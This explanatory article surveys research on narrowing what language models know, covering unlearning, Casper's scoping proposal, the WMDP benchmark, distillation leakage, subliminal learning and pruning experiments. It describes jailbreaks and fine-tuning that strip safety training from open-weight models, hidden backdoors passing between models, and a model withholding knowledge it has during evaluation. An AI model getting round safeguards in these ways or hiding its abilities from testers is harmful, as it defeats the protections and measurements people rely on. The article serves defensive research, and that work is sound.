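# Removing unnecessary knowledge from AI models by distillation and pruning, and whether it reduces misuse

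## What it means for a model to know only what it needs

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large collections of text, which gives them some competence in most subjects that people write about. A product built on such a model usually uses only a small part of that range, so researchers have asked whether a developer can make a model that keeps the abilities the product needs and lacks the others. This matters for safety because some of the unneeded knowledge concerns pathogens, chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. Here, a model "knows" a subject if something in the network allows it to produce correct answers on that subject, whether or not it ordinarily does so.

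GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 to write and run code, has knowledge of virology that few people will need when they use it to repair a web application. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it does not intend the model for conversation. It still treats the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, a category in its safety policy that brings extra safeguards. On 350 unpublished questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the model scored above 22.1%, the median score of experts in the field. It did less well at repairing common laboratory protocols, where it scored below the median expert's 42%. Its knowledge beyond coding is at least partly intentional, since OpenAI presents the model as combining strong coding with the professional knowledge of its general-purpose GPT-5.2.

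### How the surplus gets in, and how developers try to take it out

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set most of them during pretraining, in which the network predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that prediction slightly better. Encoding some virology helps a network predict the next word of a virology paper, so training favors weights that encode it, just as it favors weights that encode a better grasp of Python. A coding assistant needs more than code in its training data because it also has to follow instructions in ordinary English and understand what a program is for. It learns to do this from broad text, which also teaches it some virology.

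The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples to fit it to a task or to make it polite, helpful and unwilling to assist with crimes. This changes what the model does on inputs like the examples, but it puts little pressure on the weights to lose abilities that the examples don't involve.

Developers can use several methods to remove unneeded knowledge from a model or keep the model from learning it. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. If the training inputs come only from the product's own task, the student has less opportunity to learn what the teacher knows about other things. Pruning deletes weights, neurons, layers or other components from a trained network, ideally ones that the task does not use. Unlearning trains a finished model further to remove chosen knowledge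 or skills, normally using a forget set of examples of what should go and a retain set of examples of what should stay. Data filtering removes unwanted material from the corpus before pretraining starts. A developer can also try to confine sensitive knowledge to a part of the network that can later be removed. This is similar to the security principle of least privilege, under which each user gets only the access a job requires.

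All of these can fail by hiding an ability that remains in the network. Suppression stops an ability from appearing in outputs, whereas removal takes away the internal structure that supports it. Researchers have not always distinguished the two. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict goal for unlearning, under which the changed system should neither show nor retain the targeted knowledge and should perform as before on everything unrelated. Soon after, the paper describes the same goal as "suppression or removal".

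OpenAI's testing practice distinguishes between refusing to answer and not knowing the answer. GPT-5.3-Codex refused, or gave a deliberately limited answer to, 8.3% of the questions in a test of the practical know-how behind biological threats. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts such refusals as successes, because otherwise a model that withholds its knowledge would appear to lack it.

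The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of unlearning, each tied to the attackers it would stop. At the lowest level, behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the material under standard prompts, which is enough against people who can only send it ordinary text. At the middle level, the knowledge is weaker but not entirely gone. The highest level, true forgetting, would hold even against someone with full access to the weights, and the survey treats it as an open problem. A method that pushes test scores lower has not necessarily reached a higher level, because stronger suppression need not mean better removal, according to the evidence collected in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026).

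### Casper's proposal

The idea that a model's knowledge should match its job, in the form that later work took up, dates to Stephen Casper's research agenda of December 2023, *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*. Casper began from two kinds of failure. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training, kept drawing out harmful abilities that developers had tried to train away. Fine-tuning could also undo safety training outright, in one cited study with as few as ten examples. He took both as signs that the abilities had been there all along. Safety training rewards or corrects what a model outputs, not what it encodes, and the studies he gathered suggested that fine-tuning leaves the mechanisms formed in pretraining largely unchanged.

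Casper's remedy was for advanced AI systems in high-stakes settings to know only what the intended application requires. He said he was not calling for narrow AI, since the list of wanted abilities might be long. An image generator, for example, can be useful for almost everything people want from it without being able to produce fake pornography of real people.

Casper called limiting a model in this way "scoping" and distinguished two kinds. In passive scoping, which works like a whitelist, the developer names the wanted task and makes the model incapable of anything else, either by making it forget other things or by never letting it learn them. In active scoping, which works like a blacklist, the developer names particular abilities and deletes them. A blacklist does less damage to a general-purpose product, but it covers only dangers that someone has thought of. Casper argued for scoping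 mainly because of failures that nobody can draw out or foresee before release, such as hidden backdoors and unanticipated kinds of misuse. A whitelist works better against those failures, but the developer must know in advance everything the task will require.

Casper proposed distillation and pruning as whitelist methods. He reasoned that if a developer compresses a network while preserving its performance only on some target tasks, the network will tend to lose its other abilities. Earlier work had linked compression to this kind of loss in deep networks, usually as an unwelcome side effect, and he suggested using it deliberately. The idea was a plausible conjecture, but he offered no experiment to test it. He acknowledged that nobody had systematically studied compression as a way to scope language models, or understood well how compression affects robustness. He also thought strict curation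 of training data was underrated, but cautioned that a model might still learn to do harm from text that looks benign, and that one trained on very restricted data might be too weak to be worth adapting.

Casper also distinguished between removing facts, tendencies and skills. Facts, such as the ingredients of a weapon, link specific items, and researchers already had tools for editing them. Tendencies, such as dishonesty, and skills, such as writing a certain type of code, are more diffuse, and he knew of little work on editing skills. The distinction matters for misuse because someone attempting something difficult may need a model's skill at diagnosing failures more than any single fact.

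Most useful for what followed was his set of requirements for a well-scoped model, which he illustrated with knowledge that could serve bioterrorism.

| Requirement | What it would mean for a model scoped against bioterrorism |
|---|---|
| Works in ordinary use | The model fails an exam on making novel pathogens |
| Works in unusual circumstances | It also fails when the exam is in a language with little training text |
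| Withstands jailbreaks | Prompts that have defeated other models draw out no weapon instructions |
| Withstands fine-tuning | It still fails after training to be unconditionally helpful, or on a little dual-use biology |
| Withstands learning from the prompt | It cannot help an attacker who pastes in related research papers |
| Leaves nothing to extract | A classifier reading its internal activity cannot tell whether a described procedure would work |
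| Beats a simple baseline | It is safer than an ordinary model with an instruction to feign ignorance |
| Avoids side effects | It remains a good general assistant and can pass a school biology exam |

"Dual-use" here means serving both beneficial and harmful ends, as most of virology does. A model that has only learned to refuse can meet the requirement for ordinary use and possibly the one for jailbreaks. It is much less likely to meet those for fine-tuning and inspection of the internals, which bypass the refusal and reach any knowledge the model still has. A model that has lost all knowledge of the subject could still fail the requirement about pasted papers, simply because it reads well.

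### Why declining to answer is something else

The word "scoping" soon acquired a second meaning. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues at IBM Research (2024) addressed a commercial nuisance, which is that bots built for a single purpose will answer anything. A shopping assistant, for example, will write code on request. They wanted a model to answer the queries it was deployed to handle and to reply "I cannot answer that" to all others.

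They tested this on models of seven to eight billion weights from three families, normally with 2,048 example requests to accept and 2,048 to reject. The simplest method was a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text. Other methods fine-tuned the model to refuse unwanted requests, or trained a separate classifier on the model's internal activity to decide whether a request was in scope. Another method, Circuit Breakers, changes the model's internal representation of unwanted requests until it no longer resembles the original, so the model outputs repeated words.

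The results depended heavily on whether the unwanted requests resembled those in training. In one experiment, the model was supposed to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarizing and judging sentiment, and reject mathematics and programming. With the system prompt alone, it rejected 70% of mathematics and programming requests and 42% of other off-topic requests, of kinds absent from the training examples. Fine-tuning raised the rejection rate for mathematics and programming to 95% but lowered it for the other off-topic requests to 28%. With Circuit Breakers, the rates were 100% and 79%, respectively. Yunis and colleagues judged that no method came close to perfect under adversarial prompts.

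The study is useful for keeping a bot on topic, but it does not establish whether the model lost any knowledge. The researchers detected refusals by looking for words such as "cannot" or "unable" in the first thirty characters of a reply, and for Circuit Breakers they also looked for repeated text. A model that had forgotten how to multiply would have scored the same as one that could multiply but declined. The design of the methods gives strong reason to think that the knowledge stayed. The classifier does not alter the language model at all. The other trained methods used LoRA, which adds small matrices alongside the original weights without changing them, so anyone who can remove the additions recovers the original model. An analysis of internal activity also suggests that the knowledge stayed after ordinary fine-tuning, which changed the model's representation of only the last part of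 a prompt and left what Yunis and colleagues called "cracks" for an attacker.

A smaller follow-up did measure performance outside the permitted domain. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues tried to restrict two Llama 3.2 models, of one and three billion weights, to questions on science and mathematics. Instructions in the prompt proved fragile, as they had at IBM. Fine-tuning worked better, but accuracy on other subjects fell only modestly. The team acknowledged that the experiments were small, but the result is consistent with the idea that training on a task leaves most other knowledge intact.

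This hardly matters for a shopping assistant, since the worst outcome is that someone gets programming help at the shop's expense. It can matter a great deal when the knowledge is hazardous, depending on who can access the weights.

### Hosted models and open weights

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access to models as a spectrum, from systems that a company keeps for its own staff to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code. When a model is hosted, people reach it only through a company's service. The company can filter the text they send and receive, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts, and patch or withdraw the model. An attacker has to work through prompts, unless the company also sells fine-tuning.

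An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and alter. Once it is released, the developer cannot monitor or recall it. Anyone who holds the weights can switch off external filters, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) records that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make the work burdensome. Tamper resistance measures how much fine-tuning it takes to undo a safeguard when someone holds the weights. Many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to try, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. The worry is about the few who are highly motivated, because any one of them can produce an altered copy that others can download.

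*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. Suppressing knowledge and monitoring use may be adequate for a hosted model. Once the weights are public, however, the developer can no longer monitor use, and anyone can try to undo the suppression by fine-tuning. A safety case that relies on the model lacking certain knowledge therefore requires actually removing that knowledge.

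### Measuring what is left

Researchers needed a public way to measure hazardous knowledge without teaching anyone to build a weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that most of this field uses. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from accounts of how an attack would proceed. The biology topics include past bioweapons programmes, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and methods for reconstructing viruses. The cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to keeping control of a compromised machine, and the chemistry questions range from obtaining materials to deployment.

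The questions measure dangerous knowledge only by proxy. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard: general science that a model should keep, a middle band of precursors and neighbouring topics, and the dangerous material itself. They drew the questions from the middle band, on the theory that a model without that knowledge will also lack most of the dangerous material. To check this, they tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was close to accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a proxy for more sensitive knowledge, though both sets test that knowledge only in multiple-choice form.

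A model with a high score may not be dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. A low score is better evidence of safety, but Li and colleagues recognized that a model might retain the knowledge and decline to reveal it. The score also does not measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other resources, such as a textbook or a search engine. The same paper introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the model's internal activations on the forget set. Later studies often compare other methods with RMU.

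A model that scores low on a subject may still retain some knowledge of it. In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the scoped model on the removed subject and measure how quickly the ability returns. When Li and colleagues did this with cybersecurity text, an early version of their method could not prevent the recovery. Recovery alone is weak evidence that knowledge remained, because any capable model learns something from relevant training text. Comparing the scoped model with an oracle model, which is trained from scratch without the unwanted material, is more informative. If the scoped model relearns much faster than the oracle, part of the subject was still in its weights.

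## Distilling a model on the task's data alone

In practice, a student distilled only on the task's data still learns some of the teacher's other abilities. How much transfers depends on the form of the teacher's outputs, how closely the unwanted subject is related to the task, and the student's initial weights. When Casper proposed distillation as a whitelist method, he expected that such a student would tend to lack those other abilities.

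### The training objective

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its name and its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Running a large network, or averaging the predictions of several networks, can take too much computing power to serve many users, so they trained a small network to imitate those predictions.

The developer begins by collecting prompts or passages of text. At each position in a passage, the teacher computes a score z(v) for every token v in its vocabulary, a token being a word or word fragment. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

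p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the teacher's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T brings them closer together. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature because a good network puts nearly all its probability on one answer, but much of what it has learned shows only in the tiny probabilities it gives the wrong answers. A network that recognizes a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. At T = 1 both are so close to zero that they hardly affect training.

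The student computes its own probabilities q(v) for the same position at the same temperature. An algorithm then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

This is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly, and it is large when the student gives little probability to a token the teacher rates as likely. Developers multiply it by T² because raising the temperature shrinks the resulting adjustments to the student by about that factor. They often add a second term that rewards the student for predicting the token that actually comes next. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

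Suppose a museum wants an assistant for visitors that knows about its public gallery in Leeds but not about its secure store in York. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions York from the distillation text and keeps the sentence "The museum keeps its paintings in Leeds". For simplicity, assume the vocabulary has only three words. When predicting the last word of that sentence, the teacher gives scores of 4 to Leeds, 2 to York and 0 to soup. The untrained student gives each word a probability of one third.

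| Next word | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 2 | Student at start | Push on student's score from teacher's probabilities (T = 2) | Push from the actual next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.333 | +0.66 | +0.67 |
| York | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.333 | −0.18 | −0.33 |
| soup | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.333 | −0.49 | −0.33 |

The three terms of the divergence at T = 2 are 0.460, −0.076 and −0.118, which add up to 0.266. Multiplying by T² gives a loss of 1.06. The last two columns show the direction and relative size of the first adjustment to the student's scores. Ordinary training on the sentence lowers the scores for York and soup equally, since both are wrong, while training on the teacher's probabilities lowers the score for soup much more than the score for York. If the student comes to match the teacher exactly, it will give York a probability of 12% in normal use, even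 though York never appears in its training text.

### Current practice

Developers now routinely use distillation to make their smaller models. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training smaller models on a large model's next-token probabilities. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-phase procedure for six small models, the smallest with 0.6 billion weights. The small models first train on text generated by larger models. Each small model then generates responses to a set of prompts, and training brings its scores at each token closer to those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion weights. Alibaba used the same two phases for small models that also handle images, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

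Researchers call the second phase on-policy distillation. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain its purpose with the example of a student that makes a mistake halfway through a mathematics problem. The teacher's own solution never contains that mistake, so it doesn't show the student what to do next. If the teacher instead scores the student's own attempt, its guidance covers the situations the student gets into.

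On-policy methods often use the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), instead of the forward divergence, KL(p‖q). The forward divergence penalizes a student for leaving out anything to which the teacher assigns substantial probability, so in the museum example it penalizes forgetting York. The reverse divergence mainly penalizes a student for producing outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability, so a student could drop York altogether with little penalty. This gives developers some reason to prefer the reverse divergence when they want to keep some of the teacher's knowledge out of the student, but later experiments in this section show that it does not stop the teacher's preferences from transferring.

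Comparing full distributions takes a lot of computing resources, because the teacher must supply a score at every position for each token in a vocabulary that may hold more than a hundred thousand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping the full comparison by sending the teacher's much smaller internal activations to the machine that trains the student and rebuilding the scores there. DeepSeek-V4 also uses this technique.

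These companies want cheap general models, and their students have normally had broad pretraining before this kind of distillation begins. Distilling such a student on coding prompts would probably leave most of its knowledge of virology in place, for the same reason that fine-tuning does. A developer who wants a student without the unneeded knowledge has to start from random weights, and the distillation data must then teach the student everything it needs, including English.

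Even with broad data, distillation does not transfer everything equally well. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) trained one-billion-weight students on the same text with and without a teacher. When the student started from random weights, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. When the student had already been trained on four trillion tokens, distillation still improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts. The researchers traced this slowdown to the teacher's uncertainty. By the end of ordinary pretraining, a student had learned 67% of the facts about which the teacher was most certain but only 5% of those about which it was least certain. Most of the facts still to be learned were therefore ones for which the teacher spread its probability over many answers. On those facts,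 distillation reinforced the correct answer only about half as strongly as ordinary training did.

A distilled student may lack some obscure facts but still have the skills that are more useful for misuse, which is less helpful for preventing misuse than if it lacked the skills instead.

### What crosses when the data leave a subject out

Hinton and colleagues ran the earliest test of this, using handwritten digits. They trained a large network on all ten digits, then distilled it into a smaller "student" network using data with every image of a 3 removed. The student still classified about 87% of the threes in the test set correctly, missing 133 of 1,010. Most of those errors occurred because the student had learned that "3" was hardly ever the correct answer, which left the bias for that class, a single number in its output layer, too low. When the researchers raised that number, the student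 got 98.6% of the threes right.

Another student, distilled only on images of 7s and 8s, misclassified 47.3% of the full test set. The error rate fell to 13.2% after a similar correction to the biases for those two digits, so the student had learned a good deal about the other eight digits from images of only two.

The explanation is the same as for York. The teacher gives a small probability to 3 when the strokes on one side of an 8 resemble a 3, and a smaller one when the 8 has a different shape. Over thousands of images, the student can learn from these small probabilities what a 3 looks like. The low bias had only suppressed part of what the student had learned.

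Digits resemble each other, so a student might work out the missing class from what the classes have in common. But a teacher's probabilities can also pass on arbitrary information, and facts are often arbitrary. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) gave points in a plane random labels from three classes, so that a network could only memorize them. The teacher memorized all the points, and a student trained on 60% of them. On the remaining 40%, the student scored about 30% when trained on the plain labels, roughly what guessing would give, and about 50% when trained on the teacher's probabilities.

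In another experiment, small transformers, the type of network used in language models, memorized part of an addition table in which sums wrap around at 113. Some students reached 100% on memorized entries they had never seen, when they had the teacher's probabilities for enough of the others. By that point the probabilities constrained the student so tightly that it reproduced the teacher's outputs on every possible input, including the missing entries. The leakage was strong at a temperature of 10, but at 0.1, where the probabilities are nearly the same as plain labels, the student's performance no longer depended on the teacher. A developer can therefore reduce this kind of leakage by lowering the temperature or by training on the teacher's text alone, but gives up much of the efficiency that makes distillation attractive. These networks were tiny compared with a commercial model, and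 a language model's knowledge is far too large for a modest set of prompts to determine completely.

There is less evidence from language models. A team that studies distillation as a way to make unlearning last has described two preliminary experiments but has not published detailed results. In both, the teacher still had the unwanted ability, and the team left the forget data out of the distillation set. One experiment used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, in which the material to keep and the material to remove probably appear in very similar contexts. The student still did well on the forget data. In the other, the team distilled on English and left out Korean, and the student did not learn Korean.

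The difference probably lies in how often the teacher's predictions on the retained text involve the unwanted subject. Suppose a developer wanted a story-writing model that knows nothing about trees. A story about a child in a garden has many points where "tree" would be a natural next word. The teacher gives "tree" some probability at each of them, even if the story goes on to mention a flower, so the student learns where trees are likely to appear. An English sentence has almost no points where a Korean word is likely, so the teacher's predictions on it show the student almost nothing about which Korean word would follow another.

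If this explanation holds, a coding assistant distilled on code would probably pick up little virology, since the next token in a program rarely depends on how to culture a virus. An assistant for a hospital laboratory would be much harder to limit, because its ordinary work would often require the teacher to predict text on topics close to the hazardous material. Stricter filtering of the text would only partly help. The developer would have to find every harmless sentence where the teacher's probabilities reveal hazardous knowledge, and the most likely next word there may look innocent. Changing the teacher's predictions before distillation, which a later section covers, avoids this search.

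Distilling on one subject can also change a student's skills in others. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, distilled students of 1.5 and 7 billion weights on mathematics prompts alone and tested them on programming and science. When teacher and student came from the same base model, the student's programming approached the teacher's level. One teacher was good at mathematics but worse than its student at science, and distilling from it on mathematics prompts lowered the student's science score. Mathematics problems that the teacher never solved were as useful as ones it always solved, which suggests that the student was learning a way of reasoning rather than a set of answers.

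Much less ability transferred from one subject to another when the teacher came from a different base model, even when it was the stronger of the two teachers. The students already had some ability in programming and science, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn a new body of knowledge from unrelated prompts. Still, the result means that a developer cannot assume that the subject of the prompts limits which abilities change.

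### Subliminal learning

The importance of a common origin is clearest in an odd effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for their favorite animal, some students name the cat.

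They attributed it to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher gets its trait through a small change d to those weights. On any input, including a list of numbers, this shifts the teacher's outputs by about Jd, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The student trains to close that gap. If the loss is the squared difference between outputs, one training step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that direction and d is dᵀJᵀJd, the squared length of Jd, which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly toward the teacher's weights, and tends to pick up the trait, unless the change has no effect on the numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently to weight changes, and nothing guarantees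 that matching the teacher's numbers will move it toward a love of cats.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the argument covers a single small training step, while real training takes thousands. Experiments have still largely agreed with the argument. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer through number lists in both directions between two model families, OLMo and Qwen. When the OLMo teacher had a preference for cats, its Qwen students named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training. Results for dogs and tigers were also at or below their starting levels. From Qwen to OLMo, the changes were small or negative. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much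 weaker transfer between different models than within the same model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that different starting weights weaken the effect but don't always prevent it. They used families of small models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. With number lists, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model developed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the comparison group. Among those students, the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% of students exceeded the comparison group, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A few gained far more, up to 61 points, but the strongest transfer between different models often required so much training that the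 student's general language ability declined.

Training on the teacher's probabilities removed most of the protection. The students continued passages of ordinary text, the researchers screened out any mention of the animal, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and students from the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer was visible in the teacher's probabilities, because the teacher raised the probability of animal words at points where the text did not use them, just as the museum's teacher did with York. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the comparison of teacher and student probabilities, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. Comparing only the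 teacher's few most likely tokens, which some developers do to save computing power, did not reduce transfer, which was strongest when the comparison kept between 5 and 30 tokens per position.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the number-list effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt matched the one used in training, compared with 13% with no prompt and 9% before training. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights in a 160-million-weight model, so transfer does not require LoRA.

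A favorite animal is also very little information to transmit. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other studies have passed on hidden backdoors and some capabilities, but its example of a capability is predicting the outputs of a small random network. None of these experiments tried to pass on a laboratory procedure, which contains far more information, through lists of numbers. For scoping, leakage through the teacher's probabilities on related text is the more realistic concern.

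Still, the results give a developer a reason to start the student from random weights. Developers often save money by starting the student from weights taken from the teacher, so that it learns faster. But such a student inherits some of the teacher's knowledge directly, and it is also the kind most susceptible to subliminal learning.

### Why not train a specialist from scratch?

If a teacher model passes unwanted knowledge to its student, a developer might prefer to train a small network on the task's data alone. This works well for some tasks, but for others the narrow data may be too hard to learn from without training on something simpler. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built an artificial task to show how this can happen.

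The task uses strings of zeros and ones. In a small version, each string has three control bits followed by nine task bits, and each control bit controls a different group of three task bits. The network has to output whether the number of ones is odd or even, counting only the task bits whose control bits are switched on. For example, the task bits could be 101 100 001, where the first control bit controls 101, the second controls 100, and the third controls 001.

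| Control bits | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 2 | even |
| 010 | 100 | 1 | odd |
| 001 | 001 | 1 | odd |
| 111 | 101 100 001 | 4 | even |

The first three rows are simple tasks, and the last is a composite of them. A network that has learned the simple tasks has an easy way to do the composite one, because it only needs to count how many of the three groups are odd. Here two are odd, so the total is even. If a network is trained only on composite examples, nothing in its data indicates that the groups exist.

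The main experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits, with four task bits in each group, so the composite task depended on 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

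The likely reason is the number of possible combinations. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64, but nearly 500 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that finds 15 of the 16 still does no better than chance, because the missing bit can flip the answer. The researchers think a network trained on the mixture works out the four small groups in its first layer and combines the results in its second. Networks with only one hidden layer, which have less room to split the work this way, learned the composite task less often and much more slowly.

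If programming or medicine has this kind of structure, a developer who trains only on the finished task may get a weak model, as Casper feared, and even a narrow product would need a stage of broad training. The experiment does not measure how often real tasks have this structure. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived", since they designed it so that the composite skill would be almost impossible to learn directly, and they note that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text. Real task data also tend to include easy examples along with hard ones. A large collection of code, for example, contains many short, simple functions, which could serve the same purpose as the simple tasks in the experiment without adding any virology.

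If broad training is necessary, the developer has to train a general model first and then narrow it. Distillation is one way to narrow it, but Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that methods based on pruning the general model did better in their comparisons.

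## Pruning the parts a task does not use

Because pruning starts from a finished general model, the pruned network can already handle English and programming, and the developer avoids most of the training a new student model would need. Pruning narrows the model's knowledge only if the deleted components contain the unwanted knowledge and the remaining ones do not. In the networks researchers have examined, different skills often share components, so deletion alone rarely separates them cleanly.

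### Scoring the components

A developer first scores each component by how much removing it changes the model's loss on the task, which measures how badly the model predicts the task's data. The developer then deletes the lowest-scoring components and briefly trains the smaller model on the task to recover lost performance.

Michaud and colleagues call this change in loss the ablation score. Let θ stand for all the model's weights, g for the weights that belong to one component, and θ∖g for the model with the weights in g set to zero. For a neuron, g contains the weights leading into it, the weights leading out of it and its bias. If L is the average loss on the task, the score is

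s(g) = | L(θ) − L(θ∖g) |

Because of the absolute value, a component whose deletion would improve the loss also gets a high score and stays in the model.

Measuring this score means running the model again for every component, which takes too long when there are more than a hundred thousand neurons. The alternative is to estimate it from the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The estimate multiplies each slope by the distance from the weight's present value to zero:

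ŝ(g) = | Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ)(−θᵢ) |, where the sum runs over the weights in g.

A single gradient calculation then scores every component, but the estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as a component's weights are reduced to zero. Suppose two components have one weight each. The first weight, w, contributes (w − 2.1)² to the loss, and the second, v, contributes (v − 1)².

| Weight | Present value | Slope | Estimated change if deleted | True change if deleted |
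|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 2 | −0.2 | 0.40 | 4.40 |
| v | 0.5 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The estimate ranks w as less important, so the developer would delete it first and do nearly six times as much damage. Training has already brought w close to its best value, where the loss is almost flat, so the slope there barely indicates how steeply the loss rises further away.

In Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about one billion weights, the estimate worked moderately well for neurons. Michaud and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between the logarithms of the estimated and true scores. The correlation was only 0.05 for entries in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Deleting an entry affects every layer, which probably makes a straight-line estimate much less accurate.

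A developer can also train the model to become easier to prune. The group lasso is a penalty on the size of each component's weights:

R(θ) = Σ √( Σ θᵢ² ), where the inner sum runs over the weights in one component and the outer sum over all components.

Training then minimizes L + λR on the task's data, where a larger λ strengthens the penalty. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the penalty. If those two weights belong to different neurons, they add 3 + 4 = 7. Training can therefore lower the penalty by concentrating what the task needs in fewer neurons. The penalty also pushes a component's weights toward zero with the same strength however small they become, so components that the task does not use shrink almost to zero.

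### Two skills in one small network

Michaud and colleagues tested these ideas on the parity puzzle they had used in their experiments on training specialists from scratch. This time, a network learned two separate families of puzzles, each with three simple tasks and one composite task. They then tried to preserve the network's ability to do the first family's composite task while removing its ability to do the second's.

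Pruning removed the neurons that scored lowest on the first composite task. Accuracy fell quickly, but 1,000 steps of further training on that task could restore it even after fairly heavy pruning. That was too little training to learn the task from scratch, so some of the mechanism for it must have survived.

The researchers pruned as far as they could while still being able to restore the wanted task to 98% accuracy, but a little training on the unwanted task could often recover some skill at it too. Some neurons had high ablation scores for both families of tasks, so deleting them would have damaged both. The result varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks the same procedure removed the unwanted task robustly.

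The group lasso made the separation much more reliable. After 10,000 steps of training on the wanted task with the penalty, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing that task, and they could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. The penalty had pushed the network to discard parts that ordinary training would have left alone. But these networks had only two hidden layers and a handful of skills, and the researchers could test every skill they wanted to remove.

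### Digits and Python

Michaud and colleagues first compared pruning with distillation on more natural data by building networks that recognize only even handwritten digits. They started from a general digit classifier with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and required every narrow network to reach 97% accuracy. Pruning with either the group lasso or gradient-based scores needed fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch to produce a network of a given size. Pruning could also make smaller networks, whereas the other methods could not consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. Deleting most of the network quickly and then repairing it often worked best, although the group lasso was very sensitive to its settings.

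The language-model experiment used Python files from GitHub. The researchers removed 50% to 95% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and 50% to 90% of the entries in its residual stream, then retrained what was left on Python. For comparison, they trained new models of various sizes on the same kind of data, some from scratch and some by distillation from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Pruning needed substantially less data than either alternative to reach the same loss on Python at the same model size. The group lasso made Llama easier to prune but slightly worsened its predictions, and pruning and retraining without it seemed more efficient.

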